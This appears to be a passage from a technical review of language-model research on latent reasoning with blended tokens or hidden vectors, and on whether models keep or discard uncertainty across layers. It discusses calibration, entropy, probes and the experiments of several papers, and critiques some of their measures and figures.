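### Removing the latent steps

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether trained models depend on their latent steps. They used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on ProsQA. They then removed the latent steps and checked which of the two possible answers received the higher probability.

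GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without latent steps. The largest drop from removing them was in the smallest SmolLM2 model, from 93.3% to 92.3%, or three of the 300 validation questions. Each result comes from a single training run, but the agreement between four models makes it fairly convincing that latent steps had little effect on accuracy. However, on a separate set of 500 questions, 17 were answered correctly only with latent steps.

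The researchers also applied the output matrix to the vector at each latent step and sorted the highest-scoring concepts into four groups: the correct next concept, wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In a model trained on written reasoning, the correct next concept scored highest until the last step, when the final answer did. In the fine-tuned Coconut model, the final answer scored highest from the beginning. The model had apparently found the answer while processing the question and then copied it from step to step.

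They found similar behaviour on ProntoQA, another logic task, where the answer is true or false. Before the first latent step, the fine-tuned model gave the correct word about 93% of the total probability it assigned to "true" and "false". This share fell to about 60% during latent reasoning and recovered afterwards.

In two-layer models trained from scratch, by contrast, the correct next concept had the highest probability at intermediate steps, but wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. Removing the latent steps reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

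These models clearly depend on their latent steps, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% must usually output either the wrong answer or something else, such as the next concept on the path. The drop therefore includes some disruption caused by the missing steps as well as the loss of whatever the vectors contained.

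### Problems for the pretraining explanation

The fine-tuned models didn't use superposition because they could answer 99% of the questions in a single pass, without keeping several candidates. The contrast between the two groups of models therefore doesn't establish that pretraining prevents superposition. Testing whether pretraining removed the ability would require a task that the model can't solve without latent steps. GSM8K would be a better choice than ProsQA, given the 10-point difference that Hao and colleagues found.

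Besides pretraining, the two groups differ in how their latent vectors were trained. The curriculum of Hao and colleagues gives the latent vectors no targets of their own. The from-scratch models learned to name the first concept on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on, so the next-token loss applied directly to their vectors, and these were the vectors that kept several candidates. The probe also reads these vectors through the same output step used in training, which makes intermediate concepts easier to find in the from-scratch models.

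Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first trained some of the small models on complete written solutions, with ordinary next-token prediction, before teaching them latent reasoning. These models put slightly more probability on the correct concept but still gave wrong neighbours a substantial share. The researchers conclude that next-token pretraining can't be the only cause of the collapse. If it contributes, the amount or variety of the text may matter as well as the loss. The later latent training could also have undone an earlier collapse, which would mean the effect is reversible, at least in small models.

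They also report that entropy falls much less in the last layers of from-scratch models than in those of pretrained ones. However, the from-scratch models have a vocabulary of 40 tokens, which limits entropy to 3.7 nats, compared with 10.8 for GPT-2. If both start from an even spread over the vocabulary and end with an even split between two candidates, entropy falls by 3.0 nats in the small model and 10.1 in GPT-2. Comparing the final number of candidates would avoid this effect of vocabulary size.

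In fine-tuned GPT-2, entropy at the latent steps was low in every layer. This is expected because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. When the last hidden vector is fed back in, the logit lens starts from something close to the previous step's final prediction, so if that prediction was sharp, the next step starts out sharp too. When the model reasoned in writing, entropy had already fallen by layer 8 or 9 of 12. Neither pattern suggests a model that keeps several candidates until its last layers and then drops them. The steep fall in the last layers of Pythia-1B was measured on equal blends in a model without this training.

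### Width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that latent reasoning depends much more on a network's width (the length of its vectors) than on its depth. In two-layer models trained from scratch, accuracy rose from 64.9% at a width of 64 to 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. Adding layers didn't make up for a lack of width, as a 12-layer model with a width of 64 reached only 68.3%.

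This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, where each point needs its own direction. The graphs have about 28 points, so the trained networks needed far more dimensions than points. But width can't explain why fine-tuned GPT-2 ignored its latent steps, because its vectors have 768 dimensions, the same number as in the small models that succeeded.

In a second experiment, the researchers made networks deeper and narrower while keeping them at about 15 million parameters. Accuracy dropped from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with 12. They attribute this to the smaller width, but their other runs allow a more direct comparison. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

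| Layers | Width | Accuracy with latent steps (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 768 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 768 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 71.7 | 54.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

Width matters in shallow networks, but with 8 or 12 layers, the narrow networks did about as well as the wide ones. Most of the decline in the second experiment therefore seems to come from greater depth rather than width.

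The deeper networks also relied less on their latent steps. On average, removing these steps lowered scores by 65 points in two-layer networks of width 768 but by only 15 to 17 points in those with 8 or 12 layers. A deep network may be able to follow several links in one pass and so need the latent steps less. These results contradict the main conclusion of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, drawn from single runs, that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts. In those runs, the 12-layer model scored 91.2% with latent steps and 34.1% without them.

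The 12-layer networks are the closest comparison for the fine-tuned GPT-2, which also has 12 layers. Their average drop was 17 points, with a standard deviation of 27. Some of the shortcut behaviour in fine-tuned GPT-2 could therefore come from its depth, but three runs with such varied results are too few to tell how much pretraining adds.

### Training pretrained models to produce blends

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Latent-SFT, which gives the model blended tokens as input instead of raw hidden vectors. A copy of the model first reads a written solution in short segments and turns each segment into a distribution over the vocabulary. The main model then learns to predict these distributions, with some random noise added, and receives the corresponding blends as input. The target for each latent step is therefore a whole distribution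 rather than a single token.

With segments of two tokens, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 55.8% on four sets of simple mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning. It used about 10 latent steps instead of 57 written tokens. The average was 47.7% when raw hidden vectors replaced the blends of token embeddings. The model had become used to token embeddings in pretraining, so it probably learns more easily from inputs made from them.

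A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 73.8% to 79.8% on MATH500 and from 17.7% to 19.2% on AIME 2024. But the researchers limited reasoning to about 4,000 tokens, and the written solutions to the AIME problems averaged 4,016. Most of these solutions must have reached the limit, so the AIME comparison favours the method with shorter reasoning.

To find out whether the blends carried several lines of reasoning, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to GSM8K problems. For each solution m and latent step t, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to the solution's tokens at that step. They then averaged the logarithm of this sum over all steps and converted the averages into shares:

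score(m) = mean of log mass(m, t)

P(m) = exp(score(m)) / Σ exp(score(j))

The effective number of solutions, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of these shares, averaged 3 to 4. For most problems it was above 1.7, which the researchers treat as the threshold for parallel reasoning. They conclude that the model follows several solutions at once.

The measure can't establish this. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and one solution's tokens get three times as much probability as another's at every step. Over the whole chain, these ratios multiply to about 59,000 to 1 in favour of the first solution. But the measure averages over steps, so it gives shares of 75% and 25% and an effective number of 1.75, just above the threshold.

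A model that gives all the solutions negligible probability can score even higher. If four solutions are equally improbable, each gets a share of 25% and the effective number is 4. Alternative solutions also share many numbers and symbols, so probability on "=" or "18" may count towards all of them. Deng and colleagues report the measure only for their own models. Applying it to a model that reasons in ordinary written tokens would show what a single line of reasoning scores.

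The accuracy results show that a pretrained model can learn to produce blends and use them well, so any bias towards a single token left by pretraining does not permanently prevent the model from using this kind of input. It is not yet known whether the blends hold rival candidates or mostly neighbouring tokens from one solution.

### Several tokens from one solution

The same distinction applies to methods that deliberately put several consecutive tokens into one vector. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) averages the embeddings of two to four neighbouring tokens and trains the model to predict all the tokens in the next group. If a solution contains "3 + 4", one vector might combine "3" and "+", which are parts of the same calculation rather than alternatives to each other.

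On GSM8K, with short strings of equations as training solutions, Llama-3.2-1B scored 61.9% with written reasoning, 53.3% with groups of two tokens and 40.7% with groups of four. On a harder set of competition problems, with longer training solutions in natural language, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 52.8% to 14.2% with groups of two, often because it dropped a sign or got a number wrong and couldn't recover.

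CODI, an earlier method closer to Coconut, did equally badly on these problems. It trains a model's internal vectors just before the answer to match those of a model that has reasoned in writing. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.4% with 6 latent steps, 14.5% with 10 and 13.0% with 20. Latent reasoning that works on short equations may therefore fail on realistic solutions, whether or not the vectors hold several candidates. Yerram and colleagues trained only small models, so larger ones may do better.

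The results of Yerram and colleagues also raise doubts about the earlier comparisons. They found that more than half of the training problems in the most common data set, which Deng and colleagues also used, follow just 100 patterns. Both groups tested CODI using the same base model and written solutions of about 70 tokens, but Deng and colleagues report 13.3% on GSM8K, and Yerram and colleagues report 47.8%. Latent-SFT's lead over other latent methods could therefore be much smaller than it appears.

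*SuperThoughts* (2026) describes a related method that reads and predicts reasoning tokens in pairs, which halves the number of passes through the model. When the model's confidence is low, the method goes back to one token at a time. This makes sense for speed, but it is the opposite of holding several candidates, because the method stops combining tokens when the next step is uncertain.

### Reinforcement learning with blends

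All of these methods, including Coconut, depend on written solutions to shape the latent steps. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The method adds random noise to the embeddings of the blended tokens, so that the model tries different lines of reasoning. This allows chains of hundreds of blended tokens, far more than earlier training methods could handle.

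The models did best when they were trained with blends and then switched to ordinary tokens. If they had learned to hold several candidates in each blend, they should have done best by continuing to use blends. The benefit may instead come from the greater variety of attempts during training. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) deliberately uses blends for exploration during reinforcement learning, and has the model generate ordinary tokens afterwards.

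## What uncertainty remains in the output and inside the model

We have to compare a model's probabilities with outcomes to find out whether its final distribution is too sharp. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 at 1,000 positions, and that token comes next at about 990 of them, the model is well calibrated at those positions even though it commits to a single token each time.

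*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) concludes from earlier work that base models' next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. Calibration is harder to judge for longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin with different tokens but mean the same thing.

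### Calibration of whole answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by grouping answers by meaning. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is correct for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

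More than 650 evaluations tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. Among these models, accuracy did not correlate with calibration error, so the weaker ones were wrong more often but also less confident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by considering how the loss changes when the probabilities of a group of outputs are rescaled, an argument similar to the one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the leading group by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the confidence to 60% and the average loss by 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that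 a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss, even one whose factor varies with the model's confidence.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this point. That conclusion also requires assuming that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. A gain of 0.023 nats over a whole answer is a weak training signal, so mild overconfidence could survive. Severe overconfidence is less likely to survive because it increases the loss far more.

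How easily a model learns an adjustment depends on how well it can predict its own answers. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change its first words, long before the name appears. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding a small number of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and training the models to predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, the models that learned to predict this distribution more accurately were also better calibrated.

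The theory therefore predicts that written reasoning can break calibration, because a model usually can't determine its answer before doing the work. Base models that reasoned in writing were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, yet a fairly small share of the 50 solutions reached it. However, this measures how much separate solutions vary, not how many candidates the model holds within one solution.

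A model passes these tests if its errors cancel out. For example, it could have a confidence of 0.7 on two equal-sized sets of questions but get 90% of one set and 50% of the other right. Each question also has only one correct answer, so the tests don't cover text that could reasonably continue with either "tea" or "coffee".

### What post-training changes

Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the true probabilities, but many reinforcement learning rewards do not. Suppose answer A is right for 70% of similar questions and answer B for the other 30%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives A and B in these proportions gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always answers A gets 0.70. This reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, an effect that the commitment claim attributes to next-token pretraining.

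Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically by being overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy, and that fine-tuned version after further training on preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Fine-tuning on new data was therefore not enough to cause the problem in this model, and the change of objective seems to matter more.

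Other causes may contribute. *BaseCal* (2026) mentions biased reward models, overlap between fine-tuning and pretraining data, and forgetting during fine-tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

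Some of the lost uncertainty may reappear as sensitivity to wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording questions accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version. A model could be nearly certain of a different answer for each wording, and measuring entropy on a single prompt would miss this.

Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, unlike QwQ-32B, had no post-training, so the evidence from other base models is relevant to them. That evidence suggests that their sharp predictions on ordinary text are mostly justified, but it doesn't show whether their predictions on blended tokens are justified too.

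### Entropy over a long generation

A model can be well calibrated on human text and still go wrong on its own. Cao and colleagues compare the average entropy of a model's predictions as it writes with its average loss on text by people. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

−E[log p(model's text)] = −E[log p(human text)]

This test is stricter than the one in which Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy matched loss, because each prediction here depends on tokens the model itself generated. In their test, people had written all the preceding text.

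Cao and colleagues had base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Pythia families continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Each model received a prompt and 128 tokens of human text, then wrote up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly throughout. Their entropy on their own text started near that loss, then rose well above it.

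Small errors can build up in this way because each unusual token becomes part of the context for the next prediction. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of producing a token that derails the text, and that entropy is 2.5 nats before that and 5 nats afterwards. After 100 steps, about 10% of texts have derailed and average entropy is 2.7 nats. After 1,000 steps, 63% have derailed and the average is 4.1 nats, although the chance of derailing at each step is still 0.1%.

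Larger models help surprisingly little. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the text derails after any token that occurred only once in training. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token after training on m tokens is roughly proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For programming solutions, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so a thousand times as much data cuts the chance to a tenth. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare tokens. The measured exponents for calibration error against model size were about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code in the newer model families. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

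In long passages, base models have too much entropy. Users usually deal with this by lowering the temperature or excluding improbable tokens. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy, but like a lower temperature, it increases the loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy ended up below the loss, which means post-training left them with too little entropy.

Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is not inevitable. Their method makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to high-entropy text:

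p̃(v) ∝ p(v)^(1 + a) · exp(−a · F(v))

where F(v) is the entropy of the rest of the text after token v, and a sets the strength of the correction. If "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of 0.5, with future entropies of 100 and 110 nats, then a = 0.05 changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38. With accurate estimates of F and a suitable a at each step, the model becomes nearly entropy calibrated without any increase in loss. The method isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

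### What later positions can read

Even if the final distribution is too sharp, the model may not have lost its alternatives. Attention at later positions uses two vectors for each earlier position: a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which carries its information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, write them, leaving out normalisation, as

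K(i) = W_K(i) X(i−1)

V(i) = W_V(i) X(i−1)

where X(i−1) contains the vectors at all positions so far after layer i−1. The keys and values in the last layer therefore come from that layer's input. No layer at a later position reads the last layer's output, which affects the rest of the text only through the token that the sampling procedure picks.

In a standard transformer, a layer can read earlier positions only through the output of lower layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes this restriction. In a 32-layer model, information that first appears after layer 10 can influence 22 layers at the next position, while information that first appears after layer 30 can influence only two.

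Suppose the vector after layer 20 represents "tea" and "coffee" as almost equally likely, and the last layer turns this into a probability of 0.99 for "tea". Both candidates can still be recovered from that vector at later positions. The model could in principle also work out the alternatives again from the preceding text, which remains in the context. In ordinary generation, discarding candidates in an early layer should therefore do more harm than committing in the last one, so the early distortion that Backour measured is more worrying than a late drop in entropy.

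Experiments suggest that later positions depend relatively little on what the upper layers compute at earlier positions. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had very little effect, apart from a few near the very top. However, the second-half layers were important for the prediction at their own position. With the logit lens, predictions began moving towards the final distribution at about the layer where the effect on later positions faded. Most of these results come from ten mathematics problems, but other Llama and Qwen models showed similar patterns.

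Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the vectors for "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced them with vectors for "France" from another prompt. When they did this in the lower layers, the models answered "Paris". When they did it in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome", because they had already used the information from the "Italy" vectors.

Other tasks depended more on the upper layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could replace the vectors of earlier tokens with random ones in the top 30% of layers without affecting accuracy on questions about capitals, but only in the top 10% for short arithmetic problems. They also tried a milder change, freezing earlier tokens at their state after a given layer. Mistral-7B still needed 30 of its 32 layers to match its normal score on questions about a passage. So late commitment could sometimes remove information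 that later positions would have used.

Late commitment matters most when a method feeds the output of the final layers back in as the next input, as Soft Thinking and Coconut do. A candidate token that the model has dropped by those layers is also missing from the next input. Later steps can still attend to the lower layers of earlier latent steps, so the candidate isn't necessarily lost, but the model would have to learn to retrieve it from there.

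An architecture could also feed back more than the last layer. Fan and colleagues built a transformer in which every layer can read a weighted average of all the layers at each earlier position. On a task that required tracking three variables through 100 program statements, it scored 99.1%, while an ordinary transformer scored 33.7%. They didn't study blends or latent reasoning, but the same idea could let a latent reasoner use the candidates that were present before the model committed to one.

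### Uncertainty that next-token entropy misses

Next-token training can also lead a model to preserve uncertainty internally. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this using small artificial processes with known hidden states. To illustrate, they describe a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which step comes next.

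If the observer sees "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the observer sees "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next-token entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, but the observer's knowledge differs. If the next digit is 0, the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01" and 1 following "10".

The observer's probabilities for the possible hidden states form a belief state, η. After a new token x, the ideal update is

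η' = η T(x) / sum of the entries of η T(x)

where each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. A model that drops the distinction between "01" and "10" loses nothing on the next token, but its loss on the following one goes up. Cross-entropy over a whole sequence therefore rewards a model for keeping such distinctions.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two processes and used linear regression to recover the belief states from the hidden vectors. For a process with three hidden states, the final layer represented the belief states accurately. The other process, which produced two random bits and then a third that depended on both, had 36 belief states, many of which led to the same next-token prediction. These could be recovered from all the layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer.

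In this second process, distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network was therefore storing more than its next-token prediction.

This is a clear example of a model keeping information that is no longer visible in its final layer. That does little harm in ordinary generation, but a method like Coconut would leave the information out of its next input. However, the processes had only three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Natural language has far more possible hidden states than a model has dimensions, so a large model could store its beliefs only in compressed form. A belief about the hidden source of a text also differs from a set of candidate next tokens.

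### Reading uncertainty about an answer

In real language models, researchers have looked for a simpler signal of whether the model is uncertain about its answer as a whole. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) began by measuring this uncertainty from the model's outputs. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that implied each other, and calculated the entropy across the groups, called semantic entropy. If seven answers mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats.

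They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from a single hidden vector whether semantic entropy was high or low. They measured the probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random high-entropy question above a random low-entropy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 across four question sets and several models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The scores were only slightly lower when the probe used the vector just before the first word of the answer.

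The next-token distribution may not show this uncertainty. A model might begin its answer with "The" at a probability of 0.99 while many names remain about equally likely to follow. Conversely, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that high-entropy predictions in QwQ-32B seemed to reflect uncertainty about prepositions or punctuation rather than key concepts. Kossen and colleagues found that, for longer answers, their probes often worked best in intermediate layers. They suggest that the last layers mostly predict the next token, which may have little to do with the uncertain part of the answer.

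A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies uncertainty. On a set of biomedical questions, a probe for Llama-2-7B scored very high even in early layers, probably because it detected yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers. To test for shortcuts like this, Kossen and colleagues gave the same model trivia questions and added a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although its training had included no questions with passages. This makes it much less likely that the probe relied only on question type.

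The probe shows that one vector contains information about how much the model's whole answers vary, which would otherwise take ten samples to measure. Semantic entropy is computed from the model's own samples, so the uncertainty the probe detects also appears in the output. The probe predicts only whether semantic entropy is high or low. A vector could indicate that the answer is uncertain without containing "Paris" and "Lyon", so these results are not evidence of superposition.

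### Entropy across the layers as a sign of error

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy profiles to detect wrong answers. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, and keeps only the entropy of each result. This gives 84 values for a model with 28 layers. A small neural network then learns to separate correct from incorrect answers from these values.

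The table shows the average AUROC over four question-answering benchmarks, calculated from the individual results. The middle two rows are simple scores from the model's output, and the last two are trained classifiers.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Output entropy, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
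| Classifier on hidden vectors | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| TriLens | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The layers evidently contain information about errors that these two output scores miss. Part of TriLens's advantage comes from training on thousands of labelled answers, which the output scores did not use. But it also did better than the classifier on hidden vectors, which was trained on labels too. Adding the entropies from attention and the feed-forward networks to those from the residual stream improved the results in every comparison.

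TriLens measures a model's uncertainty as it reads correct and incorrect answers supplied by benchmarks, not as it writes its own. High entropy may therefore mean that the supplied text conflicts with what the model would have written, or that a benchmark's wrong answers differ in style from its correct ones. The most informative depth also varied and was close to the final layer on trivia questions, so the useful signal does not always disappear before the output.

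*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had six instruction-tuned or chat models answer the questions themselves, which is closer to ordinary use. Classifiers that used logit-lens features predicted whether a trivia answer was correct with 73% to 78% accuracy. This was far better than always guessing the more common outcome for Llama-2-13B, where that guess would be right 59% of the time, but only slightly better for Gemma-2-9B (77% against 74%). Asking Llama-3-8B to rate its own answer worked slightly better than the lens, so the internal signal is not always stronger than the model's own rating.

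### Calibration in intermediate layers

If the last layers add unjustified certainty, probabilities from just before them should be better calibrated than the final ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond the Final Layer*, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in many languages and models from eight families. Across the layers, they compared the probability of the model's final answer with how often that answer was correct.

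In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. The English result does not support the idea that the last layers make models overconfident. The results in other languages could support it only if the calibration errors in the last layers come from overconfidence.

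Aya's last layers may have made calibration worse by committing too strongly to one token, since its final probabilities were too high in both English and other languages. LLaMA3 was underconfident in languages other than English, so its last layers must have made calibration worse in some other way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mainly on English has adapted the final layers to English output. That would be an effect of the training data rather than of one-hot targets.

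The LLaMA3 figures also call for caution, because two of the results for Chinese are hard to reconcile unless they are based on different definitions of confidence. Zhou and colleagues report a calibration error of 41.9% but a Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, of 0.196. An average error of 0.419 would contribute at least 0.176 to that score. The model's confidence also hardly distinguished right from wrong answers in Chinese, which should add about as much again and bring the score well above 0.196.

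### From readable uncertainty to use

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the vector for a question about an obscure chemist will contain the topic, and a probe could learn that such topics make the model's answers vary, even if the model never uses the topic to adjust how cautiously it answers. Shai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They recovered belief states from the network but did not test whether it updates them as the formula describes.

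Training a model to report its uncertainty gives somewhat better evidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to make a model state a confidence p after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

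which is highest when p = q. With a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and 0.99 earns 0.41. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration as well as damage it, depending on the reward.

Before this training, the logit lens showed the model moving toward a high stated confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that the pretrained model already contained a weak confidence signal and that training taught the model to express it. The hidden vectors changed little overall, which fits this explanation. But training could also have created part of the signal. Applying the same probe to the model before and after training would help test this.

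None of this shows that a model keeps specific alternatives and returns to them later. An experiment like the swap of "Italy" and "France" could test this. Researchers could choose a position where "tea" and "coffee" are almost equally likely, let the model write "tea", and then remove the information about "coffee" from the middle-layer vectors at that position. If this made the model less likely to switch to coffee later, the model must have been using that information.
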